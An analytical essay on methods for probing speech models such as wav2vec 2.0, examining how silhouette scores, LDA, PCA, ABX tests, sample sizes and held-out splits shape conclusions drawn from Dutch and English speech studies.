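De Heer Kloots and colleagues chose silhouettes because they wanted to follow models through training, and they considered classifiers too insensitive to small differences between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They cite *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018), in which Saphra and Lopez trained a text model on English Wikipedia to predict the next word. After each of 50 passes through the data, they fitted classifiers that predicted properties such as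 part of speech from the hidden layers. The classifiers' results stayed fairly stable, even though the model's predictions improved and its hidden layers changed substantially. Saphra and Lopez concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying how a model learns. They suggest that, with enough examples, a classifier may memorize which category usually goes with each word's vector.

This is only indirect support for silhouettes. Saphra and Lopez replaced the classifiers with a form of canonical correlation analysis and did not test silhouettes. Their classifiers were also nonlinear and trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled words, whereas the Dutch probes have at most 2,000 training tokens. LDA is also fitted to labels, so it can memorize too. The silhouette can, however, still rise after accuracy has reached its ceiling.

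### How the number of categories changes the score

Imagine that the held-out tokens, like the training tokens after LDA's rescaling, have a within-class variance of 1 in every direction, and that each category is a round cloud in d dimensions. Two tokens of the same category then differ by a variance of 2 in each dimension, so their mean squared distance is 2d. If the nearest other category has its mean Δ away, the mean squared distance to its tokens is 2d + Δ². Taking square roots gives

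$$s \approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{2d}{2d+\Delta^2}}$$

With Δ = 5, two neighbouring categories barely overlap, and only 0.6% of their tokens fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. The table applies this to the five Dutch probes. The last column gives, for comparison, the accuracy a nearest-mean classifier would have if every pair of category means were 5 apart.

| Probe | Dimensions (N − 1) | Silhouette score | Accuracy |
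|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3 | 0.56 | 98% |
| Syllable type | 19 | 0.22 | 93% |
| Phone | 36 | 0.14 | 90% |
| Syllable form | 99 | 0.06 | 83% |
| Word form | 249 | 0.02 | 75% |

Accuracy falls because each token could be assigned to more wrong categories. The silhouette score falls much further because each added dimension lengthens all distances. In 249 dimensions, two tokens of the same word are typically 22.3 apart, and tokens of neighbouring words are typically 22.9 apart. The gap is small relative to the distances, but a classifier can still use it.

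Both columns describe an idealized case. Real categories aren't round or equally spaced, and held-out tokens usually vary more than the tokens that LDA was fitted to. The formula also approximates the mean distance by the square root of the mean squared distance, which is slightly inaccurate in three dimensions.

It also leaves out an effect of chance. Because b is the smallest of N − 1 averages, some other category will often be unusually close by luck, especially if each has few tokens. The word-form probe has about two test tokens per word. In the same idealization, 250 words with no real differences would score about −0.08. The chance level for a probe with many small categories is therefore below 0, which De Heer Kloots and colleagues describe as the score for random structure. Scoring the tokens again with shuffled labels would measure the chance level.

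A phone score of 0.2 and a word score of 0.1 therefore don't show that a layer separates phones better than words. De Heer Kloots and colleagues warn that the scores of different probes are on different scales, and they plot them together only to compare relative patterns. Comparing layers or models on the same probe avoids this problem because the categories and dimensions stay the same. Even then, scores in high-dimensional spaces deserve some caution, since *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024), a study of how to judge the clusters that neural networks produce, found that the silhouette and similar measures become unreliable there.

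### The choice of distance

The formula assumes Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. Many speech researchers prefer cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For LDA output, which is centred on the overall mean, cosine distance behaves much like squared Euclidean distance. In the idealized case with equally spaced means, the score becomes

$$s_{\cos} \approx 1-\frac{2d}{2d+\Delta^2}$$

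With Δ = 5, this gives about 0.81 for 3 dimensions, 0.26 for 36 and 0.05 for 249. The scores of the larger probes roughly double, but they still depend on the number of categories.

Research by the Dutch group and its collaborators has used several distances. De Heer Kloots and Knörnschild (2024), in *Exploring bat song syllable representations in self-supervised audio encoders*, used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the dimensions. Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, used cosine distance. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper on Dutch speech specifies a distance. It is likely Euclidean, because the 2025 paper cites scikit-learn for the score, and scikit-learn uses Euclidean distance by default. The record of the *SSL-NL dataset* (2025) links to that study's analysis code, which would show which distance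 it used. The choice may not affect the ranking of layers much, since *Deep Clustering Evaluation* found that the Euclidean and cosine versions of the score performed similarly when ranking clusterings.

Comparing the sizes of silhouette scores can be misleading, as Sauter and colleagues' results show. They sorted English words into 14 groups that sound alike and 9 groups with related meanings. In the seventh layer of wav2vec 2.0, the LDA silhouettes were about 0.3 for the sound groups and 0.5 for the meaning groups. These scores came from different tests, so the gap does not show that the model separates words better by meaning than by sound. Both projections had eight dimensions, which is the most LDA can provide for 9 groups but fewer than the 13 available for 14 groups. Comparisons of untrained distances show that sound dominates in such models.

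### Learning curves scaled to their own maximum

To compare when a model learns phones, words and parts of speech, de Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each probe's scores across training, normalized the curves, and marked the step at which each probe reached 95% of its maximum. Normalizing removes the difference in size, but each probe's score still rises differently with Δ. In 249 dimensions the score is nearly proportional to Δ², while in 3 dimensions it levels off as Δ grows.

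Suppose Δ rises to 5 by the end of training. In the idealized case, a probe with 3 dimensions reaches 95% of its final score when Δ is at 93% of its final value, and a probe with 249 dimensions does so when Δ is at 97%. This difference is small, but it is larger earlier in the curve, where the two probes reach half their final score at 47% and 70% of the final Δ, respectively.

Even a small change in Δ can take many training steps, because learning slows towards the end. If Δ approaches its final value exponentially, and follows the same course for both probes, the word-form probe still reaches the 95% mark 40% later than the part-of-speech probe. The delay between phones and words is only 5%. The scaling therefore mainly affects parts of speech, making them appear to be learned early. It cannot explain why de Heer Kloots and colleagues found that parts of speech came later than phones and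 words in most of their models.

### ABX, a test without fitting

An ABX test takes three tokens, with A and X from one category and B from another. A layer passes if its representation of X is closer to that of A than to that of B. The score is the percentage of triples the layer passes, and chance is 50%. The distances are computed directly on the layer's representations, without a projection or classifier.

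*A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* (2021) gives the example of two recordings of *right* and one of *light*, and points out that the test does not depend on absolute distances, which may vary between models. The test uses only the order of two distances, while the silhouette also depends on the size of the gap between them. Each triple involves just two categories, so the chance level is the same for 37 phones as for four parts of speech.

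A weakness of ABX is that its distances depend on all of a layer's dimensions, so voice, loudness and neighbouring sounds all affect which token is closest. A fitted projection can discard much of this variation.

### Four wav2vec 2.0 models tested on Dutch

The 2025 study by de Heer Kloots and colleagues applied fitted and unfitted measures to the same speech. Its question was whether training on Dutch gives a model better information about Dutch phones and words than training on other languages does. The study compared four models with the same base-size wav2vec 2.0 architecture:

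| Model | Training data |
|---|---|
| Dutch | 831 hours of conversation, interviews, news and reading |
| English | 960 hours of audiobooks |
| Multilingual | 100,000 hours of European Parliament speech in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch |
| Non-speech | 600 hours of environmental sound |

The test material came from Dutch audiobooks and, separately, from face-to-face conversations. The phone probes were tested on different speakers from those in the training data, so a probe could not succeed by learning how particular people pronounce a phone. The researchers measured the separation of 37 phones in four ways.

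The researchers trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the phone from the layer's vector; chance accuracy was 1 in 37. They also reduced the layer to 36 dimensions in two ways, with LDA, which uses the labels, and with PCA, which does not, and computed silhouettes for both projections. The ABX test compared cosine similarities in the full layer for 59 pairs of phones, such as long [oː] and short [ɔ]. It used more than 222,000 triples from the audiobooks and 66,000 from the conversations, and the three tokens in each triple came from different speakers and contexts.

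| Measure | Uses phone labels for fitting | Dutch model's advantage on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, accuracy | yes | clear |
| LDA, silhouette | yes | clear |
| PCA, silhouette | no | weak |
| ABX, cosine similarity | no | weak |

All the models had similar accuracy at the output of the convolutional part, and the advantage emerged in the Transformer. Even where it was clear, it was modest for phones. De Heer Kloots and colleagues attribute this to the many phones that Dutch shares with English and other European languages. A plot of the first principal components showed a larger difference for the vowels [yː], [øː] and [œy], which are more specific to Dutch. The Dutch model separated them better than the English and multilingual models did.

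For the word test, the researchers took 50 common words from a preschool vocabulary list, with up to nine recordings of each, all by different speakers. They fitted 49-dimensional PCA and LDA projections to six of the nine and tested them on the other three. The Dutch model's advantage appeared with both projections, which gave similar scores. For phones, LDA gave significantly higher silhouette scores than PCA.

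A further test compared the models with fastText, a text model that assigns similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. The researchers measured how strongly the distances between spoken words in a layer correlated with the distances between the same words in fastText, leaving out pairs of recordings of the same word. This measure needed no fitting either, and the Dutch model also scored higher on it.

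The English model did better on words than the non-speech model, although most of the Dutch words don't resemble English ones. De Heer Kloots and colleagues think the English model had learned to represent acoustic differences between words better, without recognizing the words. The multilingual model, whose training data included some Dutch, did better than the English one. So training on speech in general accounts for part of a word score, and training on Dutch adds to it.

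The models' training data differed in speaking style as well as language. Only the Dutch model had trained on everyday conversation, and its lead was generally larger on conversations than on audiobooks. Audiobooks are a fairer test against the English model, which had trained entirely on that style of speech. The Dutch model still scored highest on most of the audiobook tests. The ranking was the same when the researchers trained the models further to transcribe Dutch.

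### Decodable and prominent information

De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that phone information specific to Dutch may occupy a small subspace of the layer. A linear projection can find it there, but it has little influence on distances in the layer as a whole. The information would then be decodable, meaning that a probe fitted to labelled tokens can predict it for new ones, without being prominent. A prominent property accounts for much of the variation in the layer, so tokens that share it lie close together before any probe is fitted.

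A classifier can accurately separate phones that untrained distances barely distinguish. Suppose the means of two phones in an idealized layer are 5 apart along one of its 768 directions and identical along the others, and each phone's tokens have a variance of 1 in every direction. A classifier that has found the right direction labels 99.4% of tokens correctly. An ABX test with Euclidean distance gets only about 60% of triples right, because the other 767 directions add random differences to every distance. The silhouette in the full layer is 0.008. Variation in real layers is less evenly spread, so the contrast is usually smaller.

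"Small" could mean that the information takes up few dimensions, or that it takes up many dimensions that vary little compared with the rest of the layer. Either would produce a high LDA score and a low PCA or ABX score, so the Dutch results don't distinguish between them. LDA on its own cannot measure prominence, because stretching or shrinking the layer along any direction doesn't change its result.

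Sauter and colleagues compared how well the full layer, PCA and LDA separated 14 groups of similar-sounding words, 81 words in all, recorded by one speaker. In both wav2vec 2.0 and a version trained further with images, the groups were only weakly clustered in the full 768 dimensions and in the top eight principal components, but clearly separated after LDA. The weak clustering is good evidence that the groups aren't prominent. The LDA result is less secure, because the researchers checked it by leaving out one group at a time instead of testing on new words, and LDA can separate almost any grouping of 81 words in 768 dimensions.

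For the Dutch words, the similar PCA and LDA scores suggest that word identity is prominent as well as decodable. De Heer Kloots and colleagues considered whether averaging over a word's frames might cause this, but note that earlier research on English also identified words from single frames. The 50 words may also be easy to tell apart, since most common words differ in several sounds, while some phones differ in only one feature. LDA may also have scored no higher than PCA because it had only about 300 training tokens from which to find its directions.

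## Why separation on the training data proves little

A layer with 768 dimensions lets a linear probe separate a few hundred tokens under almost any labelling, including a random one. So if LDA perfectly separates the tokens it was fitted to, that alone is no evidence that the layer distinguishes the categories.

The reason is the number of unknowns. A direction w has 768 weights, and a linear boundary also needs a constant c, which makes 769 numbers to choose. Suppose the probe should give the value 1 to every token of [t] and 0 to every other token. Each token then adds one equation,

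$$w^\top v_i + c = y_i$$

where y_i is 1 or 0. With 769 unknowns, up to 769 such equations have a solution, unless some of the vectors are related in a special way (if three of them lie on one line, for instance). The meaning of the labels plays no part in this. If a researcher tossed a coin for each token and wrote down 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the equations would still have a solution.

### Cover's count

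In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out what happens when there are more points than that. For n points in d dimensions, with no special relations among them, the number of two-way labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

out of 2ⁿ possible labellings. Three points in a plane have eight labellings, and a straight line can separate all eight. Four points have 16, and a line can separate 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that pair opposite corners.

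The share of labellings that are separable, C(n, d)/2ⁿ, equals the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses produce at most d heads. For large n, the number of heads is approximately normally distributed, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives the corresponding approximation for the share. In a layer with 768 dimensions, all labellings are separable up to 769 tokens, and exactly half are separable at 1,538.

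| Training tokens | Two-way labellings that a linear boundary can separate |
|---|---|
| 300 (words, 2025 Dutch study) | 100% |
| 480 (parts of speech, 2026 Dutch study) | 100% |
| 1,480 (phones, 2026) | 93% |
| 1,600 (syllables, 2026) | 6% |
| 2,000 (word forms, 2026) | practically 0% |

37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a web page on pattern recognition, calls such theories almost useless in practice because they treat all labellings as equally probable, whereas real labels usually follow some structure in the data. This criticism is about predicting how well a classifier will do on new data. For a probe, the count only has to show whether a perfect training score could have come from meaningless labels, and with 480 tokens it always could.

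The count covers only perfect separation into two groups. Larger samples rule that out for random labels, but LDA can still appear to separate them fairly well. If a researcher shuffles the labels many times and refits LDA each time, the squared correlation ρ² between directions and labels, averaged over all N − 1 directions, comes to

$$\overline{\rho^2} = \frac{d}{n-1}$$

on the training tokens, as long as n − 1 is at least d. For 1,480 phone tokens this is 768/1,479, or 0.52. Two real categories about two standard deviations apart give the same value. Even for the 2,000 word tokens, shuffled labels would give 0.38.

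### Data piling

When the tokens are few enough, LDA can place all the tokens of each category on a single point, which statisticians call data piling. The equations above do this by placing every [t] at exactly 1 and every other token at exactly 0. Jeongyoun Ahn and J. S. Marron showed in 2010 that, for two categories, one direction places the two piles as far apart as possible. With plenty of tokens, the formula for that direction gives the ordinary LDA direction.

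Suppose a researcher takes 20 vectors from one round cloud in 768 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and labels ten of them [t] and ten [d] at random. Along Ahn and Marron's direction, the two piles are about 12 standard deviations apart. New vectors from the same cloud land near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1, whichever label they get. A plot along this direction would show the training tokens as two perfectly distinct sounds but new tokens as a single cloud.

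Piling becomes possible when S_W has no inverse, which happens when the number of tokens minus the number of categories is smaller than the number of dimensions. Scikit-learn's default solver prevents piling by discarding the directions without within-class variation, but LDA can still overfit in the remaining directions. If 480 tokens were drawn from round clouds and assigned at random to four categories, the eigenvalues on these training tokens would average about 1.6.

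### The sample sizes of the Dutch probes

De Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) fitted each projection to 80% of the tokens and scored it on the other 20%, in five rounds. In a Transformer layer, S_W can have an inverse only if the number of training tokens minus the number of categories, given in the third column of the table, is at least 768.

| Probe | Training tokens | Minus categories | Tokens per category, training / test | Errors on new tokens for two categories 5 apart |
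|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1,480 | 1,443 | 40 / 10 | 14% |
| Syllable form | 1,600 | 1,500 | 16 / 4 | 22% |
| Syllable type | 1,600 | 1,580 | 80 / 20 | 9% |
| Word form | 2,000 | 1,750 | 8 / 2 | 27% |
| Part of speech | 480 | 476 | 120 / 30 | no inverse |

The last column estimates how much a limited sample reduces accuracy. It assumes that all categories are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the two being separated have true means 5 within-class standard deviations apart. A perfectly estimated direction would then put only 0.6% of tokens on the wrong side.

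Part of the loss comes from S_W, which has 295,296 separate entries to estimate. On average, errors in S_W reduce the squared separation on new tokens to a share of about

$$1-\frac{d}{n-N}$$

which is 47% for the phones and 56% for the word forms. The rest comes from the category means. The mean of 40 tokens misses the true mean by only a fortieth of the within-class variance in any one dimension, but these errors add up over 768 dimensions. For two phones, the squared error in the difference between the means is then about 38, compared with a true squared difference of 25. With eight tokens per word it is 192.

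Overfitting thus makes training scores too high and held-out scores too low. The published Dutch scores are held-out scores, so overfitting didn't inflate them, and the layers probably separate phones and words better than the scores suggest. All Transformer layers have the same number of tokens and dimensions, so in this idealization overfitting doesn't give any of them an advantage. But the output of the convolutional part has an advantage because it has only 512 dimensions. With the same true separation, the phone probe would have an error rate of 8% there, compared with 14% on a Transformer layer.

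The estimate for syllable types is too optimistic. The 1,600 training tokens come from only 80 syllable forms, and 20 recordings of [sxaː] by the same reader are much more alike than recordings of 20 different CCVV syllables. Since the test uses new syllable forms, the number of forms matters more than the number of tokens. The same applies to the parts of speech, whose 480 training tokens come from 160 word forms.

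Another weakness of the word-form probe is that its silhouette scores for individual words are very noisy. Each word has about two test tokens, so a token's distance to its own category is usually its distance to just one other recording. The average over 250 words and five rounds is steadier.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues had a much smaller sample for their 2025 word test, with about 300 training tokens. Subtracting the 50 categories leaves 250, so the default solver would have discarded at least 518 of the 768 dimensions and estimated the within-class spread poorly in the others. PCA doesn't need an estimate of that spread.

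Overfitting may therefore explain why LDA lost the advantage over PCA that it had on phones. This is an inference from the sample sizes, and the study didn't test it. If LDA outperformed PCA when fitted to more recordings of the same words, overfitting would be a better explanation than word identity accounting for much of the variation in the layer. Both explanations could be true, since PCA could not have scored well if word identity had accounted for little of that variation.

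### False groups in the study of skulls and jaws

Biologists who compare bone shapes face a closely related problem. In geometric morphometrics, the variables are the coordinates of points marked on each specimen, so a study of a few dozen skulls may have hundreds or thousands of variables, too many for LDA. Many researchers therefore turned to between-group PCA, which applies PCA to the group means and projects all specimens onto the resulting directions. This is the second step of LDA without the rescaling that comes before it.

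Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, applied between-groups principal components analysis to pure noise. The simulation generated 30 specimens with 300 independent, normally distributed variables and divided them arbitrarily into three groups of ten. The plot showed three completely separate clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle. Bookstein repeated the simulation twelve times and got the same picture every time. Four groups of ten with 400 variables formed a tetrahedron.

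The error in the mean of ten specimens has a variance of 0.1 on each variable. Over 300 variables, these errors put two group means about 7.7 standard deviations apart. The plot shows all of this distance, but it shows the variation within groups in only two of the 300 dimensions.

Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, derived a formula for the size of the effect. If p independent variables have equal variance and there are no real differences among N groups, the share of the variance in the projection that lies between the groups is about

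$$R^2 = \frac{p}{p+n-N}$$

where n is again the total number of specimens. They checked the formula with 10,000 simulated data sets for each of two designs:

| Variables | Groups | Specimens per group | Predicted share | Average share in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 40 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 80 | 3 | 10 | 0.748 | 0.747 |

For a layer with 768 dimensions and the 300 tokens of the Dutch word test, the formula gives 0.75.

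Correlation between the variables reduces false separation, because the data then vary in fewer independent directions. Cardini and colleagues also simulated data with the correlations found in marmot jaws and vervet monkey skulls. The false separation was smaller than with independent variables but still grew as they added variables. The dimensions of a hidden layer are correlated too, so 0.75 is probably too high for a real speech model.

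The Dutch studies used PCA that ignored the labels, not between-group PCA, so it could not create groups in this way. But the morphometric results show that a projection built from the group means of the same data it displays can produce false groups, even without inverting S_W. LDA has this problem too. Cardini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adding random numbers as variables in discriminant analysis can increase the separation of groups in plots of the data used for fitting.

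### A study with 81 and 117 words

Sample size is a greater concern in the study by Sauter and colleagues, who asked whether learning from images helps a speech model represent word meanings. They compared wav2vec 2.0 with FaST-VGS+, which starts from the trained wav2vec 2.0 network and continues training on audiobooks and on spoken captions paired with pictures. For comparison, they also used the text model BERT and VG-BERT, a version of BERT trained further on captioned pictures.

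The words for the LDA tests came from more than 26,000 English recordings by one speaker. For the test of sound, the researchers chose 81 words in 14 groups, such as *handshake*, *handbrake* and *handbook*, or *assume*, *astute* and *allure*. Words in the same group had to have similar phone sequences and unrelated meanings. For the test of meaning, they chose 117 words in nine groups, including 19 vegetables, 14 vehicles, 10 emotions and 8 ethical or legal terms, and made sure that words in the same group sounded different. Both sets included groups of concrete words and groups of abstract words.

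The table gives the cosine silhouettes in eight LDA dimensions for the layers they singled out. For wav2vec 2.0, this was the seventh layer in both tests.

| Model | Sound, abstract groups | Sound, concrete groups | Meaning, abstract groups | Meaning, concrete groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| FaST-VGS+ | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| BERT | not tested | not tested | 0.34 | 0.52 |
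| VG-BERT | not tested | not tested | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Sauter and colleagues conclude that training with images improves the separation of meanings in text models but disrupts it in speech models. They also used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same items, to compare the LDA projections before and after this training. The similarity was about 0.75 for the text models and 0.46 for the speech models. In the speech models, the layers whose projections had changed the most tended to lose the most separation (a correlation of 0.72 between similarity and the change in score). In the text models, they tended to gain the most (a correlation of −0.87).

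Although wav2vec 2.0 learned from audiobooks alone, its score for meaning nearly matches BERT's on concrete groups and is clearly higher on abstract ones. The model may have learned such meanings from the contexts in which words occur. But with 117 words in 768 dimensions, LDA could also have found directions that separate only these particular words.

To tell these apart, we need to know whether LDA was scored on the same words it was fitted to. Sauter and colleagues don't state this in the paper or on their conference poster, but it should be possible to tell from the analysis code they released. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one category at a time, but this checks only whether a single group, such as the vegetables, is responsible for the result.

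The meaning test used eight directions, but LDA finds at most seven for eight groups, so the fit must have included all nine groups. The researchers therefore probably fitted LDA once to all nine and left a category out only when they computed the silhouettes. If so, they scored the same words they had used to fit LDA, unless they set some aside without mentioning it.

If so, it isn't clear what score random groups would get. Nine random groups of 13 words with an eigenvalue of 1 in each of the eight directions would have a cosine silhouette of about 0.5 on the fitted words, the same as wav2vec 2.0's score. When the data vary equally in every direction, the expected eigenvalue with scikit-learn's default solver is only 0.16, which would give a silhouette close to 0. Real layers vary unevenly, which raises the eigenvalue. The chance level may therefore differ between wav2vec 2.0 and FaST-VGS+,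 even though both had the same words and the same number of dimensions, and this could explain part of the gap between their scores.

Sauter and colleagues also measured cosine similarities without LDA, using the full layers to compare pairs of words from many speakers, relative to random pairs. After training with images, recordings of the same word became much more similar, while synonyms became slightly less similar in the later layers. This supports the claim that image training strengthened word identity rather than meaning. The claim that it damaged an existing organization of words by meaning relies much more on the LDA scores.

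### Shrinkage, shuffled labels and other remedies

Scoring held-out tokens is the most important safeguard, because directions that fit only chance patterns in the training tokens don't separate new tokens. Cardini and Polly (2020) proposed the same remedy in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots* for the plots that had misled morphometricians. Held-out scoring removes the false separation, but it can't restore real separation that was lost because the projection was estimated badly.

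Shrinkage reduces that loss. It replaces the estimated within-class covariance Σ with a mixture,

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\, s\, I$$

where s is the average variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that the average variance is 1 and that, by chance, the training tokens have a variance of only 0.001 along some direction. LDA divides by the variance, so it multiplies any difference between the means along that direction by 1,000. With α = 0.1, the variance becomes 0.101 and the factor falls to about 10. A direction with a variance of 1 isn't affected.

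Researchers can choose α using held-out training data, or let scikit-learn calculate it with the Ledoit-Wolf formula. The drawback is that, unlike with plain LDA, the result depends on how much a layer stretches different directions.

Applying PCA before LDA also reduces the number of dimensions to estimate. If the 2025 word test had kept 100 principal components, its 250 remaining degrees of freedom would have been enough to invert S_W. But PCA may discard the distinction the probe is meant to find. Researchers also have to fit the PCA to the training tokens only.

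Shuffling the labels shows what score to expect by chance. The researcher assigns the existing labels to the tokens at random, fits LDA again and scores it in the same way. If the real labels score higher than all of 99 shuffles, a result this good would occur by chance at most once in a hundred times. For syllable types and parts of speech, the shuffle should keep all recordings of a form under the same label. Giving three recordings of *huis* different labels would separate similar tokens that the real labels keep together, which would make the comparison unfair. For Sauter and colleagues' words, the researcher could shuffle the 117 words among the nine groups for each model separately, which would also show whether chance level differs between the models.

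More training tokens improve the estimates of both the covariance and the means. To keep 90% of the squared separation despite errors in S_W, a probe on 768 dimensions needs about 7,680 more training tokens than categories. That is about 209 tokens for each of 37 phones, or 32 for each of 250 words. Pasad, Shi and Livescu came closer to this than the Dutch probes did. They computed CCA scores from about 5,600 training segments for 39 phones, which would keep 86% of the squared separation in a base-size layer even without the small constants they added to the covariance matrices. An audiobook reader produces 7,700 phones in roughly a quarter of an hour, so a larger phone sample mainly takes more computing time. Rare syllables and words are harder to collect, so shrinkage is more practical for them.

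## Which examples are held out, and what each split tests

A held-out score only supports conclusions about examples like the held-out ones. If a probe learned [strɑft] from 16 recordings and the test contains four more, a good score shows that it can recognize [strɑft] again. It doesn't show how the probe would place a syllable that was absent from its training data. Researchers can hold out several kinds of example:

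| New in the test set | Example | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of known forms | More recordings of [strɑft] | The layer separates these particular forms | Whether forms of the same class have anything in common |
| Forms of known classes (form-disjoint split) | A CCVV syllable absent from training | Forms of a class share something in the layer | What they share, which may only be a vowel |
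| Speakers (speaker-disjoint split) | An [aː] from an unfamiliar voice | The distinction holds across voices | Whether it holds for other forms |
| Recordings | Tokens from another audiobook | The probe does not depend on one session or text | Whether it holds for other voices and forms |
| Classes | Seven phones absent from training | The directions also separate categories that LDA was not fitted to | Which property those directions follow |

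Holding out whole phones is unusual, because a classifier can't predict a phone that wasn't among its training labels. But a researcher could fit LDA to 30 of the 37 phones, project tokens of the other seven onto the resulting 29 directions, and compute a silhouette score for those seven.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) held out whole forms only for syllable types and parts of speech. For phones, syllable forms and word forms, they held out tokens, because each form is its own class in those tasks and a probe with no training examples of [stər] would have no category for it.

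The rule matters for the syllable data because a random split would put about 16 of the 20 tokens of each form in training and about four in the test. The probe could then memorize the 100 forms and the type of each.

LDA can learn which forms belong to which type even if the types are meaningless. Suppose a researcher randomly divides the 100 forms into 20 groups of five. With only 100 forms in 768 dimensions, a direction that singles out any one group almost always exists. New recordings of the same forms would land near the old ones, so the probe would seem to have found 20 syllable types. A form-disjoint split tests the probe on forms absent from training, where a classifier that had only memorized the groups would be right about one time in 20.

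### Lexical memorization and control tasks

Researchers who work on text ran into this problem earlier. Several groups had trained classifiers to recognize pairs in which the first word names a kind of the second, such as *cat* and *animal*. In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues argued that such classifiers mostly ignore the relation and instead learn that *animal* is a typical broader term, so they tend to accept it whatever the other word is. Levy's group called this lexical memorization and proposed a lexical split, in which no word appears in both the training and test sets.

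A lexical split can discard much of the data. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) kept only 28,295 of its 70,679 word pairs, because it had to drop every pair whose two words fell on different sides of the split. The effect on scores varies. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) found no dramatic fall with a lexical split and took this as a sign that classifiers can generalize beyond the words they were trained on. *HyperLex* (2016) recommends reporting results on both random and lexical splits, partly because systems in practice often have to handle new combinations of words that were in their training data.

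Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, directly measured how much a probe can memorize. They probed ELMo, a text model, using the Penn Treebank, an English corpus with a part-of-speech tag on every word. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each distinct word and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can only learn these tags by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

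| Probe | Input | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe scores slightly higher on the real tags with the first layer than with the second, but it also memorizes words more easily from the first layer, so the small lead may come from word identity. The untrained network nearly matches both layers but has the lowest selectivity of the three.

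The linear probe's 71.2% is the most relevant figure for LDA, which is also linear. Using few dimensions doesn't prevent memorization either. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still got 64.0% of the random tags right when limited to ten dimensions, fewer than the 19 in the Dutch syllable-type probe.

Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task can be no higher than the share of test tokens whose word occurs in training, plus chance on the rest. In a form-disjoint split, no test word occurs in training, so the split prevents the memorization that a control task measures.

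*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like *love* would always have the same tag although it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe got 74.5% of the random tags right even though other evidence suggested it was selective, and concludes that control accuracy depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe. That makes selectivity a less clean way to compare layers than Hewitt and Liang hoped. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how compactly a probe can encode the labels.

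*Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) used a related check when testing whether HuBERT distinguishes aspirated consonants, those with a puff of air, from unaspirated ones. Its probe performed at ceiling, which could have meant that it would succeed at any task. But the same kind of probe did badly on negative controls, distinctions with no basis in phonology. Those probes had only 16 dimensions for the speech-trained model.

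### One held-out syllable per type

The silhouette score weakens the form-disjoint test for syllable types. With five forms per type and five folds, the natural arrangement holds out one form of each type in every round. The test set then has 20 forms with 20 tokens each. The distance from a token of [sxaː] to its own category is just its distance to the other 19 tokens of [sxaː], because the test set contains no other CCVV syllable.

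The score will therefore be positive if the recordings of [sxaː] lie close together and away from the other 19 syllables, even if they are far from the CCVV syllables used in training and in the middle of the CVC ones.

By a rough calculation, the effect could be large. Suppose the 19 directions are unrelated to syllable types, and half the variation within each type comes from differences between its forms. If the clusters are round and the within-type variance is 1, two tokens of the same form are about 4.4 apart, and tokens of the nearest other form are about 5.4 away. That gives a silhouette score of about 0.2, close to the 0.22 that well-separated types would get in the earlier idealized example.

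De Heer Kloots and colleagues do not say how they assigned forms to folds. If they did so at random, regardless of type, about 42% of the held-out forms would each be the only form of its type in the test set. The published scores for syllable types may therefore partly measure how well the layer separates syllable forms.

Researchers could avoid this by measuring the distance from held-out tokens to the training tokens of each type, or by counting how often the training mean nearest a held-out token has the right type (chance is 5%). They could also refit the probe with forms randomly assigned to types, as in a control task. If the silhouette score hardly fell, the original score would mostly reflect the clustering of individual forms.

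The part-of-speech probe is much less exposed to this problem. With an even split, each test set has ten words per category and three tokens of each word. Each noun token is then compared with 29 other noun tokens, 27 of which are of different nouns.

### What a held-out syllable shares with its type

A probe could place held-out forms near the right training forms without responding to syllable structure, because the forms of a type often share sounds. All the CV and CCV forms contain schwa, as do the five CVC forms, [vər], [dər], [lək], [kər] and [təx]. All 15 forms in the three types that begin with CCC, such as [spreː], [strɑf] and [sxrɪkt], start with [s], another consonant and [r].

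Some forms are also nearly identical. The CVVC forms include [voːr], [vaːr] and [veːr], and the CVVCCC forms include [kaːtst] and [laːtst]. If [veːr] is in the test set, the training set still contains two syllables that differ from it only in the vowel.

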